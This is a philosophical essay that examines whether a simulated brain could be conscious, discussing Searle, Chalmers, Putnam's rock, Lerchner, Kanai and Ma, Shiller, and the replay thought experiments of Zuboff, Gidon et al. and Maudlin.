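**Flight** also depends on more than how an aeroplane's parts affect one another, because an aeroplane on the ground is not flying even if its parts go on affecting one another as before. A simulation can still share some properties of a real flight. Conscious Entities observes that a simulated flight to Paris leaves us where we were but calculates the same route we would take if we went.

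A simulation of **addition** really adds. A circuit adds if its outputs are related to its inputs as sums are to the numbers added, and gears can do this as well as transistors. One of Hofstadter's students doubts that a cash register really calculates, since nothing in it understands arithmetic. Sandy replies that if feeling like a schoolchild doing sums were part of calculating, a genuine calculating program would have to make careless mistakes and doodle on its paper. She is right about what "calculate" ordinarily means. But if addition requires no experience, we can infer little about whether a simulation can have experience from the fact that it can add.

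However, the function we say a component computes can depend on how we read its signals. Take a component whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If we read "high" as *true*, the component computes AND. If we read "high" as *false*, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same component computes OR. Mark O'Brien, a defender of computationalism, used this example in the comments on Conscious Entities. He argued that the two readings describe the same computation in different symbols, so the choice between them could make no difference to experience. Searle would say that the example shows how much of a computation depends on the people who interpret it. The simulated calculator and the original both need someone to interpret their signals as numbers. Consciousness presumably doesn't need an interpreter, so addition is an imperfect model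 for it.

A simulation can have **memory** in the sense that a past event changes its state and that change affects what it does later. If a programmer gave the fruit fly model a rule for changing its connections, and the simulated fly learned to refuse a bitter food, the model would really have stored something.

But a man can't remember his wedding unless he had one. A computer model of his brain might start with the same stored traces, even though it never had a wedding. Chalmers makes an exception for mental properties, such as knowledge, that depend partly on the outside world, and this kind of memory belongs with them. Recalling a wedding also usually feels like something, and whether a simulation would keep that feeling is the original question.

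**Chess** played by a simulation is still chess. People play it with wooden pieces, on screens and by post. If a laptop simulates an old chess computer and checkmates you, you have lost a game of chess. The laptop doesn't need to reproduce how the old machine chose its moves, because any program that makes legal moves is playing chess. Playing chess therefore depends on less than the player's full causal topology. A mental state might depend on much more of it, in which case playing like a grandmaster would not be evidence of having a grandmaster's experiences.

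### Where to put consciousness

Comparing consciousness to digestion or to addition doesn't settle whether a simulation would have it, because each comparison assumes the answer. Someone who says that consciousness is like digestion or rain has assumed that its physical composition is essential, and someone who says that it is like addition or a letter has assumed that it isn't.

Chalmers treats simulated hurricanes and simulated brains differently because wind and air are part of the concept of a hurricane, so a computer obviously can't contain one. Nothing so obvious rules out a conscious computer, because neurons aren't part of the concept of experience. But hydrogen isn't part of the everyday concept of water either, and water turned out to be H₂O. Identity theorists expect consciousness to turn out to be a brain process in the same way, and reflecting on the concept of consciousness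 can't show that they are wrong.

Chalmers separates mental properties that we define by their causal roles, such as learning and perception, from conscious experience, which he thinks we probably can't define that way. These causally defined properties pass his test fairly directly, as long as the system has the right environment. For experience he needs a further argument, which involves replacing neurons with silicon chips one at a time.

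In a separate argument, Searle imagined running a program for understanding Chinese himself, by following its instructions for handling symbols. He pointed out that he could do this without understanding a word of Chinese. He concluded that a program deals only in the shapes of symbols (their syntax), and that shapes alone never amount to meaning. Chalmers replies that this confuses a program with a computer running it. The program is an abstract object, but the computer has circuits and voltages that affect one another, much as neurons do. Chalmers attributes the understanding to the whole system, of which the man handling the symbols is only one part.

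Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, makes the same distinction with an example from arithmetic. A program on a shelf can't add 2 and 2, but that doesn't show that a running computer can't. These replies weaken Searle's argument from syntax. They don't establish that a running computer understands or feels anything, since the voltages in a computer simulating rain also affect one another without producing rain.

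Dennett thinks the brain's product is control of a body, which a computer can really supply. A robot wired to a fast enough brain simulation will dodge a real car. If brains instead secreted consciousness as glands secrete milk, a simulation would not produce any. Searle agreed that a device might control a body but thought this irrelevant, because the robot could behave perfectly and have no experience. Dennett concluded that Searle was relying on intuitions about consciousness, despite what he said about syntax. That seems fair, but a sceptic could say something similar about Dennett, who has to persuade us that control of a body is all there is to explain.

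Dennett also thinks speed matters. He compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. The slow machine could never guide a body through the world, so he allows that we might call only the fast one a mind. A functionalist who cares only about the pattern of causes would have to treat the two machines alike.

Kanai and Ma would require anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious to name a structure that matters for consciousness and that the simulation lacks. This is a reasonable demand of someone who asserts that the simulation is *not* conscious. But their main result assumes that consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, and they acknowledge that it does not refute theories that tie consciousness to a particular substrate. Someone who doesn't know what consciousness depends on can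 decline to call the simulation conscious without naming such a structure.

### The argument from computable physics

Some computationalists think they can avoid this dispute by starting from physics. O'Brien's argument, as Conscious Entities summarises it, assumes naturalism, roughly the view that the world ultimately consists of physical processes. Its second premise is that a computer can simulate any physical process as precisely as we like. A computer could then simulate a whole brain, and O'Brien concludes that the simulation could be conscious.

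Critics have questioned whether a computer could simulate the brain's physics. The physicist Roger Penrose speculated that the brain exploits effects of quantum gravity that no computer could calculate. Chalmers found no evidence for such effects in current physics. He also considered the worry that a computer has to round off quantities that vary continuously in the brain, and that these small errors might grow until the simulation behaves differently from the original. But brains are noisy, so the simulation would still do something the original might have done with slightly different noise.

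Even if we grant both assumptions, the conclusion doesn't follow. Rain is also a physical process that a computer can simulate, so if the argument worked for consciousness, it would also prove that simulated rain is wet.

It helps to write down what an accurate simulation guarantees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives a narrow definition of a computer simulation as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. Let *b* be the state of a brain and D(*b*) its state a moment later. Let e(*b*) be the numbers that describe *b*, and let P be what the program does to those numbers in one step. The simulation is accurate if

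P(e(*b*)) ≈ e(D(*b*)).

In other words, calculating from the present numbers gives nearly the same result as waiting for the brain to change and then measuring it. That is a guarantee of correct prediction. If the brain warms from 37 to 38 degrees, a number in memory goes from 37 to 38, while the chip may stay at 60 degrees throughout. To get from prediction to a shared property F, we need another premise:

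If a brain in state *b* has F, then a computer that holds e(*b*) and runs P has F.

A simulation need not have the temperature of what it simulates, but it does have a brain's organisational invariants if the program reproduces the brain's pattern of causes as well as its successive states. The argument that a simulated brain would be conscious therefore needs the premise that consciousness is an organisational invariant, which the two sides already disputed before the argument appealed to physics. That premise doesn't follow from naturalism, because identity theorists are naturalists and reject it.

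O'Brien answers the charge that a simulation might leave out whatever matters by imagining one that simplifies nothing and represents every feature of the brain, so the simulated person would behave exactly as a real one does. He thinks it would be simpler to suppose that she has the same mental states than to invent a second kind that only look the same. This is persuasive for beliefs, if having a belief is a matter of what one is disposed to say and do. But representing everything isn't enough for experience, since even a perfect simulation of a storm, which represents every drop of water, contains no water.

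However, he says he wants to show only that conscious computers are not obviously absurd, which doesn't require him to prove the missing premise.

Conscious Entities also doubts that the simulation preserves the brain's causes. One brain event simply causes another, whereas a program sets a flag to represent the first event and then a flag to represent the second. O'Brien answers that the memory state representing the first flag is itself part of the physical chain that raises the second. He is right that they are physically connected, but the chain also runs through a processor and a list of stored instructions, and nothing in the brain corresponds to these. Whether the computer has the brain's pattern of causes, or that pattern mixed with a different one, depends on what we require of a machine before we say it is running a process.

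## When a machine counts as running a process

A machine *implements* an abstract computation, or runs it, when its physical states change in step with the computation's rules. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes the simplest account of this relation, which needs only a mapping f from the machine's physical states to the states of the computation. Suppose the machine is in a physical state p, that f maps p to the computational state A, and that A leads to B under the rules. The machine must then go into a physical state that f maps to B. The condition has the same form as the one for an accurate simulation, except that it relates a machine to an abstract computation:

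f(the machine's next physical state) = the state that follows f(p) under the rules.

A car's indicator lamp implements a small computation in this sense. The computation has two states, A and B, and two rules, A → B and B → A. Let f assign A to every physical state in which the bulb glows, whatever the exact temperature of its filament, and B to every state in which it is dark. As the lamp blinks, its physical states map to A, B, A, B, which follows the rules.

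### The rock and the wall

Far too many things satisfy this account. Putnam, who had once proposed that mental states are states of an automaton, claimed in 1988 to have proved that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof and tries to block it.

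Take a rock lying in the sun for four minutes. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let r₁ stand for all the exact states it passes through in the first minute, r₂ for those in the second, and so on. Now define f like this:

| Time | State of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | r₁ | A |
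| 12:01 to 12:02 | r₂ | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | r₃ | A |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | r₄ | B |

The rock's state corresponds to A whenever the rock is in r₁ or r₃, and to B whenever it is in r₂ or r₄. The rock goes from r₁ to r₂, which matches A → B, then to r₃, which matches B → A, and then to r₄, which matches A → B again. So by the simple account, the rock runs the same computation as the indicator lamp.

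With another mapping, the same rock runs a different computation during the same four minutes. If we map r₁ to *one*, r₂ to *two*, and both r₃ and r₄ to *stop*, the rock has counted to two and halted. The same method works for large automata. If we could list the successive states of a brain simulation that receives no input, we could pair them with successive states of the rock. Anyone who thinks that the right computation is enough for consciousness would then have to say that the rock is conscious. Putnam preferred to give up on computation as a foundation for the theory of mind.

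Searle reached a similar result with a less formal argument. He claimed that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word processor of the time, as Shagrir recalls in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. Searle concluded that people assign computations to matter and that physicists never discover them there.

### How Chalmers blocks the argument

Some critics say that "r₁ or r₃" isn't a genuine physical state, because the only reason to group r₁ with r₃ is to make the mapping work. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he thinks nobody has an adequate objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones, and we would need one if having a mind is an objective matter.

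He objects instead that the mapping covers only what the rock actually did. If a cloud had hidden the sun at 12:02, the rock would have cooled into a state that f doesn't map to anything. The lamp's circuit, by contrast, would have made it blink on a cloudy day too. Chalmers therefore requires the transitions to be lawful, meaning that if the machine were in any state that f maps to A, it would go into one that f maps to B, however it got into the first state. He applies this to every rule of the automaton, including those not used on a particular run. Philosophers call facts about what would have happened *counterfactuals*.

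This requirement defeats Putnam's mapping as it stands, but Chalmers shows that it is surprisingly easy to meet. A rock needs only a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that ticks through a fixed series of states regardless of outside conditions (he suggests that radioactive decay might provide one). The dial is a part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it in, such as a mark on the rock's surface. For example, an automaton might have the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. With the dial at 1, odd ticks map to A and even ticks to B. With the dial at 2, odd ticks map to C and even ticks to D. Even if the dial stays at 1, the rock would have followed the other two rules had the dial been at 2. In general, any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, provided the clock doesn't run out of new states.

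Chalmers accepts this result but attributes it to the automata's lack of input. Without input, an automaton can only follow one or a few fixed sequences of states until it repeats itself or stops, whereas a mind's next state depends on what happens to it. So he turns to automata whose next state depends on both the present state and an input.

Suppose we replace the blinking lamp with one that switches between A and B when somebody presses a button and otherwise stays as it is. Let the rock be at its first tick, which we map to A. The rock's next state has to map to B if somebody presses the button and to A if nobody does. But the rock's clock goes to the second tick in either case, and f can't map one physical state to both A and B. No mapping can fix this, because the rock doesn't respond to the button.

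But suppose the rock gains a permanent scratch at each moment, long if somebody pressed the button and short if not. Each history of button presses then puts the rock into a different state. We can map the state to A if the number of long scratches is even and to B if it is odd, and every rule holds, including those for presses that nobody made. Chalmers calls such a record an input memory. He proves that a system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior as the system. His example is a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives. With an input memory and a dial, the machine also implements an automaton that tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 regardless, a result Chalmers calls "quite counterintuitive".

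If any record of past inputs could stand in for an internal organisation, two systems that behaved alike and kept such records would have the same mental states. This would be a serious problem for functionalists, who hold that internal organisation matters as well as behaviour.

Chalmers responds by requiring states with separate parts. He defines a *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of components [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ], with a rule for how each component changes. To implement it, a machine needs a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another according to the rules, which scratches on a rock don't do. A network of 100 neurons, each either firing or silent, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. An ordinary automaton could represent each state with a single label that has no internal structure, but the combinatorial version needs 100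 regions. If each neuron's next state depends on five others, each region must respond correctly to all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of states of the five regions that affect it, even when someone changes one region and leaves the rest alone.

### What remains of the problem

These requirements exclude the rock, but some forms of the problem remain. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period, every open system goes through the *trace* of an automaton running a program, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually occupies. Chalmers agrees that Putnam's construction captures a trace but denies that a trace is enough. They therefore disagree about whether transitions that never happen could make a difference to experience.

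Shagrir raises another difficulty. One physical system can implement several complex automata at once, and if each were sufficient for a mind, the system would have several minds. He argues that such cases undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. A system with several minds is less absurd than a conscious rock, but multiple implementation would mean that the physical facts about a machine don't settle which computation is *the* process it is running.

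An online essay, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, uses computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation takes, to answer this whole family of arguments. The scratched rock shows why this reply is appealing. To find out whether the rock is in state A, someone has to count the scratches and work out whether the number is even, which is all the lamp was supposed to compute. Finding the mapping for a rock that "runs" a brain would likewise involve calculating what the brain does. But a mapping is a mathematical object that exists whether or not anyone calculates it, so a defender of this reply needs to explain why the work it would take us to find the mapping bears on whether the rock has experiences.

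Stricter requirements can exclude too much. An ordinary computer may move a number within its memory while running a program, so a strict reading of "a distinct physical region for each component" might exclude the computer as well as the rock. Chalmers mentions that there are alternatives to his stipulation about regions. *Computation in Context* finds that no reply to Putnam and Searle has clearly won, and proposes that what a system computes is relative to a context. That may be acceptable in computer science, where people's purposes supply the context, but whether someone is in pain shouldn't depend on an observer's purposes.

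### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that no added requirement can repair the mapping, because someone always has to make it. He works at Google DeepMind, which lists the paper among its publications, but he is its only author and writes in his own name.

Lerchner distinguishes two things that engineers tend to treat as one. *Discretisation* is physical. A transistor settles into one of a few stable conditions, such as holding at five volts, and small disturbances don't dislodge it. *Alphabetisation* means assigning these conditions to a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. Lerchner holds that physics accounts for the stable conditions but never the alphabet, because someone has to decide that a range of slightly different voltages will count as the same symbol. He calls this person the *mapmaker* and argues that the mapmaker must be conscious, because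 the states of a computation are concepts, and concepts come from experience. A person gets the concept of red, for example, by encountering many red things and extracting what those experiences have in common.

Computational functionalists think that physical processes carry out computations and that computations give rise to consciousness. Lerchner thinks they have the order backwards. In his view, certain physical processes give rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and computation begins only when they attach symbols to those concepts. A program therefore could not produce the first conscious being, just as a map could not produce the first mapmaker. Lerchner doesn't restrict consciousness to living things. He thinks a synthetic system might be conscious if it had the right physical dynamics, but the program it ran would not make it conscious.

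His distinction between stable conditions and symbols is sound, but it is less clear that a mapmaker has to do the grouping. In his own example, a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, a real physical change that makes no difference to the computation. He explains this by saying that the mapmaker has treated the two voltages as identical. But if both are well above the threshold of the next component in the circuit, that component will respond to them in the same way. Engineers chose the threshold, but once they have built the circuit, the component will keep responding to both voltages in the same way even if everyone who understands the circuit has died.

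Lerchner uses what he calls the melody paradox to argue that computation needs a mapmaker. A device steps through a series of stable voltages. Depending on how we assign symbols to them, we can read the series as a melody, the same melody backwards, a list of share prices or noise. Nothing in the voltages favours one reading, so he concludes that the computation isn't in the device.

The share-price example shows that the device doesn't determine what its states are *about*. A functionalist can agree and reply, as O'Brien did about AND and OR, that the two readings give different names to one pattern of transitions. Likewise, a position of the hands on Lerchner's analogue clock means three o'clock only because people give it that meaning, but the minute hand goes round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand whether or not anyone can tell the time.

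A fixed key does not always let us read the melody backwards. Suppose the melody is C, C, D and the device uses one voltage for each note, so that it holds the same voltage twice and then changes. To hear D, C, C, we would have to read the repeated voltage as D the first time and C the second, which no fixed key allows. The backwards reading works only if the device never returns to an earlier state, which is the feature of the rock that Putnam used. Chalmers's requirements deal with this reading for the same reasons. The reading as noise is harder to dismiss because grouping the voltages more coarsely or finely can change the pattern itself.

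Of Lerchner's claims, functionalists have the most reason to reject the claim that the states of a computation are concepts. State A of the indicator lamp is defined by its place in a pattern, and the lamp may fit that pattern without anyone having thought of it, so the state doesn't have to be anyone's concept. Describing something as a computation takes a mind, but so does describing an orbit as an ellipse, and planets had elliptical orbits before there were astronomers. Lerchner would reply that an orbit has its shape by itself while a computation doesn't. That reply depends on his claim about alphabets, so the claim about concepts can't be used to support it.

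Lerchner also makes an exception for living things. He writes that a brain needs no inner reader to sort its signals into categories, because the organism's metabolism directly filters the continuous environment into distinct states. But if a physical process can divide its own states in an organism, we need to know why one can't in a circuit. Lerchner answers that the organism is an experiencing subject and the circuit isn't, which is what his argument was supposed to establish.

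### Does content do any work?

Lerchner also makes a separate argument about causes. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts, and the machine would do the same if its symbols stood for nothing. So the content of the symbols has no effect on what happens, and only the physical *vehicle*, the voltages, does. A real experience, by contrast, must have physical effects, because when people in pain say so, their vocal cords move air.

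Lerchner is right that content people assign from outside has no effect on the machine, as when someone renames a variable from "temperature" to "pain". But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold, and an identity theorist still holds that pain has all the effects of the neural activity, because the pain *is* that activity. A functionalist can likewise say that whatever voltages fill the role of pain in a machine make it cry out.

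This reply raises a well-known difficulty. If the voltages are enough to cause the cry, it isn't obvious what is left for the *role* to cause, and functionalists disagree about how to answer. But the difficulty applies to roles in brains as much as to roles in computers, so it gives us no reason to judge a functionalist account of a simulated brain differently from one of a real brain.

Lerchner then argues that, since only the silicon has causal powers, anyone who thinks that running an algorithm produces experience must think that the chip can have experiences because of its material alone, whatever algorithm it runs. This doesn't follow, because the same chip goes through different electrical events when it runs different programs. Someone could hold that some of these sequences involve experience and others don't, just as the same brain tissue is conscious when a person is awake and perhaps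 not under anaesthetic.

An Effective Altruism Forum post that links to *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) notes that two criticisms of the paper had come up repeatedly, including in a post by Shelly Albaum, and that Lerchner had replied to both. Lerchner presents his argument as one that needs no finished theory of consciousness, but it does need the substantial claim that experience comes from particular physical and metabolic dynamics and is in place before any computation. Someone who already accepts this claim has a reason, even without the argument about symbols, to deny that programs are conscious.

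### States that belong to the machine

Kanai and Ma share some of Lerchner's starting point, although they don't cite him. They agree that a computation that exists only in an observer's reading of a machine can't make the machine conscious, but they deny that all computations depend on an observer in this way. To distinguish the two kinds, they define four relations that a machine can have to a brain or to a computation.

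| Relation | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the target's | Numbers in a climate model that a scientist reads as air pressures |
| Implementation | The machine's states follow the computation's transitions across the relevant inputs and disturbances, under some mapping | A machine whose states an observer has sorted with an ingenious code that keeps working |
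| Intrinsic realisation | Implementation, in which the states are causal divisions of the machine itself | A circuit that responds only to whether a voltage is high or low |
| Duplication | The same organisation in the same kind of physical material | A second brain made of living neurons |

Kanai and Ma think that intrinsic realisation is what matters for consciousness. They consider external simulation too weak and duplication unnecessary. One machine can stand in more than one of these relations. For example, a program that scientists interpret as a brain might also physically have the brain's causal organisation. The line between implementation and intrinsic realisation is less sharp than the table suggests, because a code that survives every relevant disturbance already captures much of how the machine works.

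They identify the machine's own states by setting five conditions on a *partition*, which is a way of sorting all of a system's physical states into groups. Suppose a circuit's voltage can be anywhere from zero to five volts, and the next component switches at 2.5. (Engineers design real circuits to keep the voltage away from this threshold.) One partition sorts the voltages into high and low, while a rival sorts them by whether the number of millivolts, rounded down, is odd or even.

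Physical causes within the system must carry it from group to group. Interventions must also have regular effects on the groups and on whatever we measure. If we push the voltage from low to high, the next component switches every time, whereas pushing it from an even number of millivolts to an odd one usually does nothing at all. The structure must stay the same when we rename the system's variables, and causal role must define the groups, as opposed to anyone's opinion about what they mean. The last condition, *dynamical closure*, is the most precise. The present group, together with the input and any intervention, must determine the next group. If Π(x) is the group that contains the state x, then for any two states x and y,

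if Π(x) = Π(y), then Π(next state of x) = Π(next state of y),

as long as both receive the same input and the same intervention. High and low voltages pass this test. Odd and even ones fail, because 2,001 and 3,001 millivolts have the same effect on the next component as 2,002 and 3,002 respectively, but not the same effect as each other.

The rock's partition into "r₁ or r₃" and "r₂ or r₄" looks closed only if we consider just the four minutes that actually happened. If we warm the rock slightly at 12:01, it enters states that belong to neither group. The rock with a clock and a dial is a harder case, because odd ticks would reliably follow even ones. It should still fail, because nothing else the rock does depends on whether a tick is odd or even.

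This is a good answer to Lerchner's claim that a mapmaker always imposes the grouping of voltages. Anyone can test a partition for closure by experiment, and the outcome doesn't depend on what the symbols mean to them. It is a less complete answer to his point about coarser and finer groupings. If all of a system's states are in a single group, the partition is closed because there is only one group to go to. The partition is also closed if every exact state has its own group and the system is deterministic. A computer running a brain simulation might have several closed partitions between these extremes, including one for its bits and another for the simulated neurons, and we can't use closure to determine which of them matters for experience.

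Kanai and Ma call this the grain-selection problem and admit that they haven't solved it. Integrated information theory has a rule that selects one grain and excludes the others. Kanai and Ma don't adopt that rule, and they leave open whether a system could be conscious at more than one grain at once.

Kanai and Ma's main result holds only once someone has fixed the grain, the level of detail at which a system is described. Let K(P) be the causal organisation of a system P at that grain, and let Q be some property of its experience. If Q depends only on K, and a machine M has the same organisation as a brain B, then Q(M) = Q(B). Kanai and Ma say that this follows almost at once from the definitions, and that the main difficulty is justifying the assumption that Q depends only on K.

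No machine will match a brain exactly, so the principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences has a version for approximate matches. In that version, if the organisations of the brain and the machine differ by less than ε, their experiences differ by less than L × ε, where L measures how sensitive experience is to changes in organisation. Nobody knows the value of L or has an agreed way to measure differences in organisation or experience.

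Other parts of the framework are also unfinished. Kanai and Ma work out the mathematics only for deterministic systems that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps, while brains are noisy and change continuously. They have no general method for extracting the organisation of an arbitrary physical system. The system's own physical organisation is also supposed to determine which interventions count as "admissible" under their conditions, but in practice researchers would have to rely on theories of consciousness to decide which ones to try. For these reasons they don't say whether an ordinary digital computer could have a brain's organisation, though they think the answer depends on its hardware and software together.

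### The right organisation in the wrong way

In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Shiller (2023) examines that hardware and software more closely. He starts from functionalism and argues that a computer might implement the right organisation "but do so in the wrong way".

Shiller uses the term *carving* for a way of dividing a system into parts and assigning states to them. On a very permissive functionalism, a system has a brain's organisation if at least one carving makes the right claims about its parts true. Shiller tests this idea on machines that nobody could build. In one, shelves along an immense wall hold frozen human brains, one for every state that a brain can be in. A computer moves an arrow from brain to brain. At each step, it compares candidates with the brain now at the arrow and with the incoming sensory signals, and stops at one that could come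 next according to the laws of neural activity. If "the brain" means whatever the arrow is pointing at, then this brain changes over time as a living one would, and would have changed appropriately if the signals had been different, even though every brain on the wall stays frozen.

Shiller concludes that the parts of a conscious system need *integrity*, meaning that something besides the role we have given each part should hold it together. The parts of the wall of brains lack this, because each time the arrow moves, different matter, on another shelf, makes up "the visual cortex".

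Ordinary computers have milder versions of the same oddity. A neuron's material stays much the same from year to year, or at least changes gradually. But when a computer runs an artificial neural network, the operating system puts the network's numbers wherever there is free memory, and may put them somewhere else on the next run. If several processors share the work, the machine may not assign the network's next layer to one of them until just before that layer runs. Neurons also act on each other directly, by releasing chemicals, while a number in memory stays the same until a processor loads it, changes it and writes it back. An anatomist can trace a circuit of neurons by its connections, but a region of computer memory is a uniform array of bits, so finding the ones that represent a simulated neuron requires following the program's instructions through a long chain of references.

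Shiller suggests similar requirements, such as robustness. A brain keeps working when single neurons fire at random, whereas one wrong bit in a program's instructions can stop the program.

Shiller finds the case for each requirement, taken alone, "somewhat weak", and it is hard to design a thought experiment that violates only one and still provokes a clear intuition. Some of the proposed requirements might also exclude people. If every part of a conscious system had to be a single connected piece of matter, we couldn't be sure that the functional parts of a human brain would qualify. Many of the requirements can also be met to different degrees, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that a system either has experience or doesn't. Chalmers has objected to the requirement of natural states for this reason, while Shiller thinks functionalists may have to accept that consciousness has vague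 boundaries.

The contrast between active neurons and passive data also needs qualification. A stored bit is a physical charge or voltage that affects what the processor does when it reads the bit. But the bit cannot change the next bit on its own.

These requirements all concern engineering choices and don't rule out a conscious machine. Suppose two companies run the same simulation of a brain. One uses a rented data centre, where the simulated neurons move between memory chips from hour to hour. The other builds a chip with a permanent circuit for every neuron and a wire for every connection. On the simple mapping account, both machines run the same process, but a functionalist who accepts Shiller's requirements could think that only the chip might be conscious.

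## Recordings, lookup tables and idle parts

Chalmers answered Putnam's rock argument by asking what a machine would have done in other states and with other inputs. That is a sensible way to decide what a machine computes, but it is less obvious that a headache at noon could depend on what would have happened if circumstances had been different then. Recordings are a good test of this, because a recording can repeat everything a system did on one occasion but can do nothing else.

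### Replaying a brain

*The Story of a Brain* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain in a bath of nutrients and use electrodes to make it fire as it would if he were having pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain in two. The friends consider joining the halves with wires, but the signals would take slightly too long to cross. Instead they fit each half with a device that delivers the pulses the other half would have sent, at the right moments, so neither half now affects the other.

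A worried colleague called Cassander points out that they are discarding the normal conditions of experience one at a time. They no longer require the halves to touch, and now they are dropping the requirement that activity in one half causes activity in the other. Later they stop running the halves at the same time. The others always answer that no neuron could register the difference, and that the brain would report the same experiences if it had a mouth. A thousand years later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant. Then Spoilar realises that neurons of the same type are interchangeable. By his colleagues' reasoning, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every experience anyone could have.

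The reply that no neuron could register the difference assumes that experience depends only on what happens inside each individual neuron, which is the assumption Cassander was questioning.

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, rebuilt the story with techniques neuroscientists already use on small numbers of cells. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while instruments record every pulse from every neuron in her brain. The experimenters then play the recording back through a *voltage clamp*, a device that forces a neuron's voltage to follow a set course. Every neuron fires as it did before, and her finger presses the button again. Her neurons are still connected, but the clamp overrides any influence one might have on another.

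Next, the experimenters use light to block all the synapses in her brain and play the recording again. Finally, a surgeon cuts out her visual cortex and moves it away from the rest of the brain, with the replay running in both pieces. Further cuts would eventually separate each neuron from the others, but none of this changes the firing.

If her experience of green stops when the replay begins, the same firing occurred once with the experience and once without it, so firing is not enough for experience. If the experience continues during the replay but stops when the experimenters block the synapses or cut the tissue, they ended it without changing the firing. If it continues through all of these steps, neurons scattered across the world could together have an experience of green.

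Gidon and colleagues find two ways to avoid concluding that the scattered brain is conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness is in the brain's electromagnetic field can say that the experience changes when the surgeon moves the visual cortex, because that changes the field's shape. Someone who thinks the neurons must really affect one another can say that the experience stops as soon as the replay begins. They suspect that many theories could give either answer only by adding an ad hoc assumption. One such theory is the global workspace theory, on which consciousness is the broadcasting of information to many parts of the brain.

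The suspicion seems unfair to functional theories like that one. Broadcasting information means getting other parts of the brain to respond to it, and during the replay no part responds to any other. Functionalists defined mental states by what they cause long before anyone proposed this experiment. The suspicion is fairer when applied to theories that identify consciousness with a certain kind of firing and don't specify how the firing has to come about.

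Gidon and colleagues also compare the brain to a heart. If someone replayed the activity of a heart's muscle cells, the heart would pump blood even though the cells no longer triggered one another, and they ask why the brain should be different. But pumping is an effect the heart has on something else, and the replay preserves the brain's effects of that kind too, since the woman's finger still moves. Experience may be more like pumping, or it may depend on how the brain's parts affect each other, and the analogy gives no reason to think it is more like pumping.

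### Maudlin's Olympia

*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) holds that a computationalist can easily dismiss Zuboff's scattered brain. In an ordinary brain, it may be true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A hadn't. This is no longer true once a programmed device drives B, so the scattered neurons don't run the same program. The dismissal relies on counterfactuals, and Maudlin designed a machine to show what goes wrong when computationalists rely on them.

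He starts with a clockwork computer called Klara, whose program is supposed to produce a toothache when run on certain data. Klara stores its data in water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. At each step it checks a trough, fills or empties it if the program requires, and enters a new internal state. Since we know the program and the data, we can work out in advance which trough Klara will visit at each step and what it will do there.

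Maudlin then rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. If she returns to a trough, he places a second one at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that both are full or both are empty. He can then replace Klara with a mechanical arm that travels from left to right, filling and emptying the same troughs in the same order. Like a recording, the arm repeats Klara's actions without checking what is in the troughs. A computationalist can deny that it has a toothache, because it would make the same movements whatever the data were.

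Maudlin's last step is to add spare machinery. He puts a float in each trough, set to the water level the arm should find on arrival, and chains it to a copy of Klara. A wooden block jams the copy's gears, holding it in the state Klara would be in at that step. If the water level is wrong, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. It follows the program correctly on any data, so it satisfies the counterfactuals that the arm alone did not.

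When Olympia runs on the original data, however, the floats stay where they are and the chains hang slack. The copies of Klara do nothing at all. This brings three claims into conflict:

1. Any machine that runs the toothache program on the right data has a toothache.
2. Nothing has a toothache unless it is performing a non-trivial computation.
3. Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it.

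The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm without the spare machinery doesn't. But the activity is the same in both cases, so the third claim implies that they have the same experiences. Maudlin keeps the third claim and concludes that running a program can't be sufficient for consciousness.

Olympia includes a vast amount of extra clockwork, so one might doubt that the activity is the same. Maudlin therefore describes much smaller changes. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy, without letting it touch anything. The gears would jam if a block ever came out, so Olympia would no longer follow the program on other data. A computationalist would have to say that the metal ends the toothache. Or suppose the chains rust a little with each run, until one day they are so weak that they would snap if a float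 pulled them. On the same view, the toothache would stop that day, although nothing had moved differently.

Maudlin also applies the point to brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a person's brain on two occasions, and the recordings match pulse for pulse. Between the recordings, someone cuts a synapse that plays no part in the activity on either occasion. The researchers would naturally infer that the person had the same experience both times, but a computationalist would have to allow that the cut might have changed the experience, because it changed how the brain would have responded to other inputs. This is his most damaging example because it doesn't depend on an unusual machine.

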